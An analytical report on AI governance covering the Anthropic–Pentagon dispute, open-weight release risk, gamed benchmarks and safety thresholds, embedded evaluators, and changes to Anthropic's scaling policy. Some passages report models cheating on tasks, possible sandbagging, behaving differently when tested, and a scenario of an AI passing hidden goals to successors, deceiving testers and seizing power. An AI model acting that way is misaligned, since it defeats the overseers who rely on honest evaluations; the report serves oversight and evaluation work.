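Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over what the military may do with its models. Herrera and Nolan report that the Pentagon wanted a contract allowing "any lawful purpose". Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. When talks failed, the administration ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had never applied to an American business. The designation bars the armed forces from using the models, and contractors from using them on Pentagon work. Just Security dates the designation to February 2026, while Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government 'national security' order* (2026) gives March.

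Amodei argues for such limits on the grounds that existing law was written for a world in which governments needed people's cooperation. Soldiers can refuse an unlawful order, but a fully automated drone army might obey it. Current civil-liberties law also does not anticipate an AI system that could work out intimate details of every citizen's life from widely available information. If he is right, a promise to stay within the law would not rule out the uses that worry him most.

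The democratic argument for the Pentagon's position is that voters can remove a government that misuses a weapon, and courts can restrain it, but neither can easily replace a company's chief executive. If every supplier added its own exceptions, commanders would also have to remember a different set of prohibited uses for each tool. An appeals court accepted a further argument, that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. A supplier that can change a model might, for example, make it refuse certain tasks during an operation.

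That security argument applies to any developer that hosts or updates a model, not just Anthropic, because all of them can change the model's behaviour, whether or not they ask for exceptions in a contract. The democratic argument is better, but it supports only the government's freedom to buy from someone else, not a right to punish a company for refusing its terms.

Courts have ruled differently on the designations, partly because the government used two laws. In August 2026, a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, an appeals court upheld the other, two to one. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that the company sought a rehearing on 13 October. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation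 Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

A developer that wants similar limits would do better to publish them before negotiating with any government and to apply them to every customer, because they are then harder to portray as a judgement on one administration. The developer should also consider the business it could lose from contractors, because a designation affects them too.

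A compromise might require approval for a disputed use instead of forbidding it. Amodei suggests that fully autonomous weapons should have to respond to court orders, legislation and senior human overseers. A contract could require a named senior official to authorise each autonomous system and keep a record for Congress. Anthropic would get less protection than it asked for, since the official could approve every system, but the government would keep the decision and the official would be accountable for it.

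### Open weights and mistakes that nobody can reverse

A military with its own copy of a model's weights doesn't have to worry that the supplier will change the model. Other customers learned the risk of depending on a supplier from the Fable hold, when they lost a product within hours because of a letter they had never seen. A company running an open model on its own computers could have kept working. Spencer Fane advises companies to make sure they can switch to another supplier.

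Open weights also let researchers examine a model directly, as Zellers argued in 2019, and they keep a few companies from controlling who may use the most capable systems. Supporters add that withholding one model achieves little if a similar one is available elsewhere. Anthropic's tests give some evidence for this, since Kimi K2.7 was one of the models that could write the same exploit demonstration as Fable. Its developer, the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has published the weights of earlier Kimi models.

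People who favor a stricter threshold can point to the same episode. Anthropic could take Fable offline in an evening and add a classifier two weeks later, which would have been impossible if it had published the weights.

A simplified calculation shows how much stricter the threshold might need to be for an open model. Suppose tests leave a 5% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and criminals would use that ability to do the same amount of damage each month. If the model is hosted, the developer notices and withdraws it after one month. If the weights are public, the damage continues until society's defences catch up, perhaps after 24 months. For the expected damage to be equal, the chance of a missed ability in the open model would have to be 5% ÷ 24, or about 0.2%.

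But if another company would publish an equally capable model in four months anyway, the release adds only four months of exposure. The acceptable chance then rises to 5% ÷ 4, or 1.25%. Much of the disagreement about open weights is about how soon others will follow, and developers who want to publish have an incentive to guess that it will be soon.

OpenAI faced this choice in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers tried to make the larger model dangerous before releasing it. They trained it to comply with harmful requests and used reinforcement learning to improve its biology and hacking skills, letting it browse the web for the biology tasks. The altered model still performed worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that was below the company's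 "High" threshold. It was slightly better at biology than existing open models, but OpenAI judged that the improvement did not substantially advance what people could do with open weights.

This is a much better test for an open release than asking the original model dangerous questions, because an attacker can retrain the model too. Its two limits are that someone may later find a better training method than OpenAI's, and that the comparison with existing open models can become more permissive with each release. If every new model is 3% more dangerous than the last, each developer can call the increase marginal, but after ten releases the danger has grown by 34% (1.03^10 = 1.34). A developer can avoid this gradual increase by using a fixed baseline, such as the 2021 one in OpenAI's framework.

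Many leading Chinese developers routinely publish weights and say less in advance about what would stop them from doing so. In mid-June 2026, around the time Fable went offline, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights. The company said the model's coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, though thezvi doubted it was that good. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, signed the Seoul commitments, but METR's index lists it among the companies without a published framework. It may have tested GLM-5.2 thoroughly, but outsiders have no threshold to compare the results with.

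*DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) describes commitments that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024, which include testing their models for severe threats. The commitments resemble Western pledges and, like many of them, do not specify a test result at which a company would keep a model's weights private.

American policy gives open developers little guidance either. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that the government largely left open-source developers out of the preview of its framework, though Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that staff of NVIDIA, whose chief executive favours open models, took part in the meetings. A small laboratory that was not at the meetings cannot know whether its next model is covered. The framework's main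 tool, early access for trusted partners, gives defenders a head start, but the weights still cannot be recalled once they are released.

A developer that wants to publish weights can first offer the model as a hosted product and look for abilities its tests missed. It can also leave dangerous biology out of the training data, which is harder to undo than a filter. If an altered copy of the model crosses a threshold, the developer can still publish a smaller version, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, provided it tests that version the same way.

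### Whether delaying a public release helps

A developer that holds a model back from the public usually keeps using it internally. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a June 2026 essay that draws on the AI 2027 scenario, argues that this can make the world less safe. It recommends that developers not delay public release unless they also slow development and internal use.

The argument concerns AI systems that can do AI research by themselves, which a company uses internally to build more capable successors. If the first system has goals its developers did not intend, or secretly serves a few people, it may pass those goals or that loyalty on to its successor. The successor may not try to seize power until after its public release, but the decisive mistake happens earlier, when the company uses the first system to build it. A test before public release therefore comes too late, and a sufficiently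 capable system might deceive the testers anyway.

Delay also widens the gap between the models a company's staff use and the models everyone else can see. If a company finishes a better model every three months and holds each one back for six, the public is always two generations behind. Legislators and independent researchers then base their decisions on systems the company has already replaced. According to the essay, giving access only to selected partners misses most of the benefits of a public release. The essay tentatively concludes that Anthropic should have released Mythos Preview soon after training it.

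One objection to public release is that criminals get the model on the same day as everyone else. According to the essay, delaying release probably reduces misuse in the short term, but this advantage is likely to fade as defenders lose the chance to learn from each model. The essay adds that attackers probably have a greater advantage over defenders in biology than in hacking, but that a model can refuse dangerous biology questions without hindering many defenders. Refusing dangerous requests is much harder in hacking, as the Fable episode shows, because attackers and defenders ask for nearly the same thing.

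The essay's case against delaying current models is weaker than its general argument. It argues that models like Mythos Preview pose little risk of a global catastrophe, but much smaller harms, such as an attack that shut down a few hospitals, would still be worth preventing. A short delay for a definite purpose, such as patching known flaws, can be worthwhile even if it slightly widens the gap, but an open-ended delay is harder to defend. The essay also concedes that public release lets competitors use a model to speed up their own AI research, and calls this plausibly the biggest drawback.

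Most release norms take effect at public release because other industries test products before selling them. As METR observes, carmakers run crash tests and drug companies run clinical trials first because the main danger is to the customer. Public release is also easy for outsiders to see. A journalist can check whether a system card appeared on launch day, but can't tell when a developer's engineers started using the model. Laws also tend to tie their requirements to public release, as SB 53 does with its public reports.

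METR points out that testing before public release does little to prevent theft of the weights, misuse by employees, or the model pursuing goals that nobody intended. The Hugging Face break-in has since shown that an unreleased model can harm outsiders. METR recommends that companies test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use, forecast what the next model will be able to do, have security for its weights in place before training it, and tell the public how they make these decisions.

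A developer that has ruled out public release must decide separately about internal use, and the right choice depends on the reason for the delay.

| Reason for keeping the model from the public | What to do about internal use |
|---|---|
| Strangers could use it to make a weapon | Allow vetted staff to use it, with monitoring |
| The model may sabotage work or escape its controls | Confine it to isolated tests |
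| The company has not finished its tests | Limit access to the testers |
| Thieves could copy the weights | Improve security first, because stopping internal use does not remove the risk |

Anthropic's three delays in November came closer to this approach than its handling of Mythos Preview in the spring. If the company had paused only the general releases, its researchers could have kept using its newest model to build a successor while the public waited for better filters.

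## How benchmarks and definitions are gamed, and how to detect it

A published threshold helps a developer plan and lets outsiders judge a release, but it also gives the developer an exact number to aim for. According to Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target. For example, if a government judges hospitals by their waiting times, some hospitals will start counting the wait later.

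AI developers want high scores on tests that help sell a model and low scores on tests where a high score would bar its release. The two kinds of test often measure nearly the same skill. Customers pay for a model that can work on a large program for hours without help, and such a model is also better at hacking and at automating AI research. A company therefore has a reason to describe the same ability generously in its launch announcement and modestly in its safety report. Readers can sometimes detect this by comparing the two documents.

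### The best of 27 versions

Chatbot Arena is a website where people enter a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A model's rating depends on how often it wins and how strong its opponents are. By 2025 it was the best-known ranking of AI models, and developers quoted their models' positions in launch announcements.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. The researchers also collected about 5,800 contests themselves and recorded the anonymous models' responses about their identity, to find models that developers were testing secretly. They found that the Arena let a few developers test many versions in private and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before it released Llama 4.

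Testing many versions of a model and reporting only the best score inflates the result even if nobody cheats. Suppose a developer makes 27 equally good versions, and each version's score contains a random error with standard deviation s. The highest of 27 such errors is, on average, about 2s. On a test of 400 questions, s is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 400), or 2.5 percentage points, for a model that can answer half of them. The best version will therefore score about 55%, although all 27 would average 50% over many such tests.

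That calculation assumes the errors are independent, but versions of one model tend to fail on the same questions. If the errors of any two versions have a correlation of ρ, the expected excess shrinks to about 2s × √(1 − ρ). Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, measured the correlation among versions of a small open model, Qwen2.5. With all the questions pooled, it was 0.90, which would cut the excess in the example from 5 points to 1.6. But many leaderboards give each benchmark equal weight, so luck on the benchmark with the fewest questions has a large effect on the average. For a score calculated that way, the correlation was only 0.46, and the excess would be 3.7 points.

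Yang and Chen also checked 394 pairs of adjacent models on a different ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard. In 391 of them, the higher model's lead was too small to be statistically convincing, even if its developer had tested only one version. Private testing makes such leads even less trustworthy, but customers should have ignored nearly all of them even without it.

A developer can fairly test 27 versions and release the one people like best, but advertising the winner's score from that comparison introduces bias, because a fresh test would usually give a lower score. Singh and colleagues want the Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit private testing to a small number of versions at a time, such as three. With three equal and independent versions, the expected excess in the example falls to about 2 points.

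"The Leaderboard Illusion" also reports that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third. This gives large developers an advantage because they can train on the data. In one experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a test of similar requests from 23.5% to 49.9%. Some of that gain may reflect real improvement, since the requests come from actual users, but it is weak evidence of how the model would handle other work.

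Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise and had complained to the Arena that its model was appearing too rarely. They disclose this and credit the Arena's organisers with maintaining a valuable service under heavy demand.

The Arena also did not guarantee that the public could use the version on its leaderboard. In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick briefly ranked second, but the ranked model was an "experimental chat version", not the model whose weights Meta had published. Customers who downloaded Maverick because of its ranking therefore got a different model. Meta had mentioned the difference in its announcement, and told The Verge that it experiments with many custom variants, which is a fair account of how developers work.

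### Choosing which benchmarks to publish

A developer can also mislead people with scores that are individually accurate. Suppose two equally good models are compared on 20 tests, and each scores higher on ten. If each developer publishes only the ten tests where its model scored higher, both can claim to have beaten the other.

Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, studied which scores companies choose to publish. They recorded every benchmark mentioned in the launch announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks they found, 146 (63%) were each used by only one developer, and 89 appeared in the announcement of just one model. Even the most popular, a mathematics competition called AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements.

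Companies also disagreed about what the tests measure. LiveCodeBench was designed to test programming, but only 54% of the announcements that used it presented it that way. Others listed it under "reasoning", and xAI at one point moved it from "coding" to "cost-efficient intelligence". A company that relabels a test can appear to have made progress in whatever area it wants to emphasise.

Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions, remained popular after errors in it became known. In July 2025, the research group FutureHouse reviewed the exam and found that published research directly contradicted about 29% of the official answers to its text-only chemistry and biology questions. If the published research is right, answering all of these questions correctly would earn a score of only about 71%, and a model could score higher only by giving wrong answers. More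 than 60% of the exam's mentions in the 2025 announcements came after this review.

Baack and colleagues conclude that companies use benchmarks mainly to tell a story of progress. Their figures fit that conclusion but do not prove it, because developers have innocent reasons to change tests. Old benchmarks saturate, and a model that generates video needs different tests from one that writes code. The study also left out system cards, where companies often report many more results than they advertise. The figures do show that a customer reading two launch announcements will often find few scores to compare.

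Independent tests are also becoming less common. In the study, 44% of the people who wrote the benchmarks worked in industry and 39% worked at universities. OpenAI's announcements featured ten benchmarks that the company had created. A company can write a good test for its own models, but it knows better than anyone what earns a high score on it.

### Low scores on dangerous abilities

Tests of dangerous capabilities can produce scores that are too low even when nobody intends to deceive. When a model does badly on a test that customers care about, engineers look for a mistake, such as a broken tool or too little time, then fix it and run the test again. They have much less reason to look for a mistake when a model does badly on a test of hacking, because the low score is good news for the company and it has a launch date to meet.

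Weak elicitation is the easiest way to pass a rule-out test. Suppose a model solves 30% of hacking tasks with basic tools and 45% with the tools a skilled attacker would use. If the company must add safeguards at 40%, it has to add them only if it tests with the better tools. Readers of a safety report that gives only the 30% figure can't see that the result depended on the choice of tools.

Outside testers have started to ask developers directly whether anything might make test results misleading. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 before release. METR gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of such questions and used another AI model to review GPT-5's written reasoning. It concluded that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, though the review found that it had cheated on many tasks. Such checks matter because models may behave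 differently when they recognise a test. The checklist depends on the company answering honestly, but a company takes a greater risk by giving a false written answer than by omitting something nobody asked about.

A company can also test a weaker version of a model than the one it releases. For example, a model might score 44% in October, gain four points a month from further training, and be released in December at 52%. If the threshold is 50% and the company reports only the October test, the model appears to be below it. Early versions can still be worth testing because some have not yet been trained to refuse dangerous requests, so their results show more clearly what the model can do. Testing both early and final versions gives the best evidence. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said that it had given outside testers early versions of its o3 model as well as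 the final candidates for launch. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic tested several versions and counted the highest score, which removes the incentive to choose a weak one.

The last way to keep a model below a threshold is to hesitate over what the results mean. Anthropic's only firm promises to delay development apply to models that cross its automated-research threshold. AI crosses it if it has plausibly helped to double the pace of progress. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

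METR, which had read both versions, calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

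Anthropic's public sentence left out the word "plausible", which mattered most because the threshold depends on what is plausible. The sentence was still literally consistent with the company's central estimate, and Anthropic could argue that faster research does not always mean faster progress, a distinction it had added to its policy in July. To its credit, the company gave METR the private version and let METR publish the criticism.

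Developers do not always hesitate to say that a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for hacking after testing it on fewer targets than its own definition required. But developers have a particular incentive to evade a threshold when crossing it looks harmless. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects that a leading developer would then change the threshold or find some other way to ignore it. He thinks companies should honour a threshold even when they believe that crossing it should not count. This restricts a model needlessly if it really is harmless, but outsiders can rely very little on a threshold if the company decides case by case whether it counts.

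### "Preview", "not frontier" and late system cards

A company can also argue that the rule does not cover the release, without manipulating its test results. Outsiders can usually assess this argument more easily, because they can read the rule and see what the company launched.

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a report on its safety tests, although it had promised the White House in 2023 to publish reports for all significant new public releases. A Google executive told TechCrunch that the company considered the model an "experimental" release and would publish a report when it made the model generally available. Google published a short report about three weeks after the launch, before general availability. But by then the public had been using the model for weeks, and calling a model experimental doesn't make it harder to misuse.

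When OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, a spokesperson told TechCrunch that it was "not a frontier model" and would not have its own system card. OpenAI later explained that the model was less intelligent than o3, which already had a card. This is a reasonable way to set priorities, because a company with dozens of models can't study them all equally. But OpenAI applied the label after it had built the model, and it had published no measurement that would have let anyone else reach the same answer. The standard for "frontier" also rises as newer models come out, so a model can stop counting as frontier within months while remaining just as able to help a criminal.

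xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, and the model card it eventually published carries the date 20 August. When researchers at other companies criticised the missing card, Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. If so, xAI could have published at least a summary on launch day. For six weeks, customers had to trust results they could not see.

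The Midas Project complained that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without the required safeguards against misaligned behaviour. The complaint depends on a phrase in the safety report OpenAI published with the model. According to Fortune, the report said that high hacking ability calls for those safeguards only when it occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods.

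That reading helps OpenAI only if GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) describes it as the company's most capable coding model and says it can "take on long-running tasks" involving research and tools. It could do this and still lack that autonomy, because a model might work for hours under a programmer's direction without being able to pursue its own plan for weeks. But OpenAI had not published a test that separates these abilities before it needed the distinction. OpenAI admits the rule is ambiguous, which does not prove evasion, but OpenAI wrote the rule and should not always get the benefit of the doubt.

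California's SB 53 has since closed some of these gaps for large developers. Its reporting duty begins when outsiders can use a model, so a developer cannot avoid it by calling a public launch a preview, or meet it by publishing the report weeks later. The law's threshold is based on training compute, which a company cannot change by relabelling a model, although efficient models can still fall below the threshold.

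### Signs and checks

| Practice | What an outsider might see | What would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising the best of many private versions | The ranked model has a different name from the product | Test the released version on new questions |
| Training on the test questions | Scores are much higher on old questions than on new ones | Write fresh questions of the same difficulty |
| Choosing favourable benchmarks | A test in the last announcement is missing from this one | Name the tests before running them, and publish every result |
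| Weak elicitation | The safety report gives the model fewer tools or attempts than the launch announcement | Run the danger tests with the set-up used for the sales figures |
| Testing an early version | The report does not identify the version | Repeat some of the tests on the released version |
| Hesitating to declare a threshold crossed | Results stay "just below" it from one report to the next | Let an outsider with the original data make the judgement |
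| Calling a launch a preview | Anyone can sign up | Apply the rule according to who has access |
| Calling a model "not frontier" | The company published no definition in advance | Compare its scores and compute with those of models that did get a report |
| Publishing the system card late | The launch announcement links to no card | Compare the two dates |

None of these signs is conclusive, but they show where to ask questions. A company may drop a benchmark because every model now scores 98% on it, or give a model fewer tools in a safety test because the task is dangerous to automate.

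Anyone can check the last row by comparing dates, and a customer with API access can run new questions on a released model. Other checks need information that only the developer has. An outsider cannot count the private versions that a company discarded, or find out whether testers stopped improving their tools once the model had passed. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research, citing a small survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) reviewed that argument with access to private material and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer to one question as a "no".

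METR also thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to support the conclusion. On the published evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It eventually agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own tests. Anthropic was probably right about the risk, but it had not shown this, and readers of its report could not have discovered the missing answer.

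### What embedded evaluators can see and publish

In September 2026, the heads of several leading developers called for embedded evaluators. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why ordinary outside testing had not been enough. Testers usually received a nearly finished model shortly before launch, so they could not have caught the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened much earlier in development. They also could not see whether the company monitored all of its internal uses of models, or how staff responded when a model did something worrying.

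More than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, soon signed an open letter about what would make such arrangements credible. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks for evaluators who:

- have no significant other business with the company and no payment that depends on what they find
- have the same access as the company's own senior risk assessors
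- can speak directly to the board
- can publish their findings and evidence, with redactions only for reasons such as security, privacy and trade secrets
- have protection from lawsuits and lost funding if the company dislikes their conclusions.

The first programmes at Anthropic and OpenAI meet these conditions unevenly.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who are the evaluators? | METR, SecureBio and Accenture | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
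| What can they see? | METR's team has access similar to an employee's | Selected models, code, data and records for each agreed project |
| What can they publish? | METR publishes its own conclusions, but Anthropic can require redactions | Apollo publishes its own conclusions, but OpenAI can request redactions and restricts the use of staff interviews |
| Who pays? | METR took no payment for its first assessment, but used free tokens | OpenAI supplies the computing power for Apollo's tests |
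| What had they found by early December 2026? | METR published two reports on 5 November | The pilot projects were still under way |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, stresses that the company cannot veto their conclusions.

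Accenture is a less obvious choice. It knows a great deal about auditing large organisations, but in December 2025 it announced a joint business group with Anthropic to help companies adopt Claude. Accenture earns money when Claude sells well, so the open letter would probably exclude it.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's first assessment at Anthropic, which shows what close access can produce. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and the use of AI. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, although it would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the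 acceleration.

The estimate relies partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, where the company's scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or competitors may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. METR could not tell which, even from inside the company, so Goodhart's law limits embedded evaluators too.

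Because of Anthropic's redactions, outsiders have to take much of this on trust. METR was at least able to list some of the important evidence it was not allowed to discuss, so readers know roughly how much they are missing. Readers of a company's own report seldom know that. Anthropic's wish not to help its competitors is a plausible reason to redact a report about how to speed up AI research, but it would be harder to accept as a reason to redact a report on whether the company had applied its release rules correctly.

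OpenAI's programme is narrower than its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. On 12 September, he pledged to give embedded evaluators the same level of access as employees. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI's 16 November announcement of its four partners, instead sets out an agreed scope for each project. Many safety researchers told NPR's Huo Jingnan (2026) that this fell far short of the promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees but praises OpenAI's choice of partners and the questions they will investigate.

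Those questions are good for detecting gamed tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task properly. METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI missed in its largest run of reinforcement learning. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that six people from Apollo will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine OpenAI's controls. Transluce's review could not finish before late December, and Apollo's work should run into March 2027.

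Goodfire, by contrast, studies the internal workings of models, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve training. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work and relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined. The reported refusal suggests some independence, but customers and regulators should probably not count Goodfire's work as an outside check.

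OpenAI's rule about staff interviews could matter most when Apollo is trying to catch gamed tests. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that testers stopped improving their tools as soon as a model had passed. If no document records this and OpenAI will not confirm it, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined to confirm something, and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI's concern is legitimate, because an employee may misremember and publishing the error would be unfair. But weak elicitation is often undocumented, so what staff remember may be the only evidence of it.

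Confidentiality can make it harder to tell whether a company adjusted its criteria after seeing the results, because outsiders can't compare a paper's drafts with the published version. In an earlier review, METR (2025) assessed OpenAI's tests of its open-weight model gpt-oss and recommended that the company give clear criteria for its danger thresholds. METR's account of OpenAI's response originally mentioned differences between a draft of OpenAI's paper and the published version. OpenAI asked METR to remove the reference because it treats drafts as confidential. METR says that its conclusions did not change.

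Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. For a security flaw, this follows the custom of warning a program's makers first. The delay makes less sense if an assessor finds that a model crossed a threshold the company said it had not crossed, because the company could release the model while the assessor waited.

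Evaluators also need to be willing to disappoint the company that invited them. A team on a six-week pilot may hope for a second invitation, which neither company has to offer. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may "not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions. Evaluators can currently publish a disagreement but cannot block a model's release. METR's judgement that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold became public on 5 November, almost four months later.

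## How developers change a commitment and reopen a barred option

A developer whose model is close to a threshold can rewrite the threshold instead of stretching a definition or running a weak test. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, the board approves it in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company publishes the new text, with a list of the differences, on or before the day it takes effect. The change doesn't need outside approval, and the public may get no advance notice.

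A promise still has some force when the company that made it can rewrite it. Suppose keeping a promise would cost a company $100 million in delayed sales, and breaking it would cost $150 million in fines, resignations and lost customers. If the company can't rewrite the promise, it will keep it. If it can rewrite the promise at a cost of $30 million in bad publicity, it will do that and release the model. It will then keep the promise only when keeping it costs less than $30 million. Anything that makes rewriting more expensive, such as a public list of changes or a sceptical board, makes the promise stronger.

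Forbidding all changes to a commitment would be worse than allowing some. Anthropic recalls that when it wrote its first policy in September 2023, language models were essentially chat programs. They now browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks. Some of the 2023 rules also turned out to be mistaken. One set a sixfold safety margin, measured in effective training compute, between a tested model and the next threshold, but nobody could predict abilities that precisely. Another required stricter safeguards once a model reached a certain level of ability to copy itself and survive without help, but Anthropic later decided that this level did not justify them.

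Outsiders therefore have to judge whether a company changed a commitment to correct it or to get out of it. This is difficult because the company will usually say in either case that it has learned something.

### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required a set of safeguards for each level of model ability. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. It allowed itself one narrow exception for competitors. In a clause that GovAI quotes, Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely unless someone stopped them.

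After a year, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and reported four lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late. It had replaced some test tasks without updating the policy, although the policy arguably required an update. Some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, and the tests in one area did not establish the sixfold margin. Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk.

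Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in October 2024, allowed six months between rounds of testing instead of three and dropped the fixed margin. Both changes are defensible, since rushed tests are often poor, but they also brought the rules into line with what Anthropic had already done.

The same version widened the competitor clause, which had previously required something close to a bad actor. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if any other developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In return, it promised to invest significantly in urging the US government to regulate. Anthropic put the clause in a footnote, while the opening of the policy still described a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Many readers understandably thought that the promise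 to pause was unconditional.

Two smaller revisions followed in the spring of 2025. In version 2.1, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. It also dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below.

On 14 May, about a week before Anthropic first had to meet its ASL-3 security standard for the launch of Claude Opus 4, it narrowed that standard in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the previous version, the only insiders Anthropic did not have to guard against were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders, so Anthropic no longer had to show that it could stop a skilled employee from stealing the weights. Anthropic argued, and may well be right, that criminals were more likely to get dangerous help through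 a jailbreak than through theft, and that few employees could steal the weights anyway.

### What version 3.0 dropped and added

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February and replaced the whole document.

| Subject | Before | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Pause, unless the competitor clause applied | No general promise to pause, only narrower promises to delay |
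| Protecting weights against hostile states | A requirement Anthropic set itself for more capable models | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| First threshold for automated research | A model can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| Duty at that threshold | Write a case showing that the risks from a misaligned model are acceptable | Pursue goals in the Roadmap |
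| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Covered | Removed |
| Hacking | Under "active assessment", with no formal threshold | Removed |
| Regular reporting | Reports on models' capabilities and safeguards | Risk Reports every three to six months, including some internal models |
| Plans for later safeguards | Outlined two levels ahead | A Frontier Safety Roadmap of non-binding goals |

In their analysis of the rewrite for GovAI, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund point out that Anthropic also changed its default. It used to start with strict safeguards for future models, which it could lower if competitors did not match them. Now it starts with weaker safeguards and raises them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. The weaker safeguards therefore apply when Anthropic can't tell what its competitors are doing.

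Some of Anthropic's promises still hold whatever competitors do, most importantly the promise to keep its existing ASL-3 protections. Anthropic also promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that is much better than its own and no more expensive to adopt, though it would not necessarily delay a model to do this.

In the new Risk Reports, Anthropic must explain why it thinks a model's benefits justify its risks. It must also acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if competitors' models are just as risky, which makes it harder to excuse those risks by pointing to the rest of the industry. But Anthropic can report that a risk is high and go ahead anyway, and Williams and Freund expect such a report to attract far less attention than a broken promise to pause.

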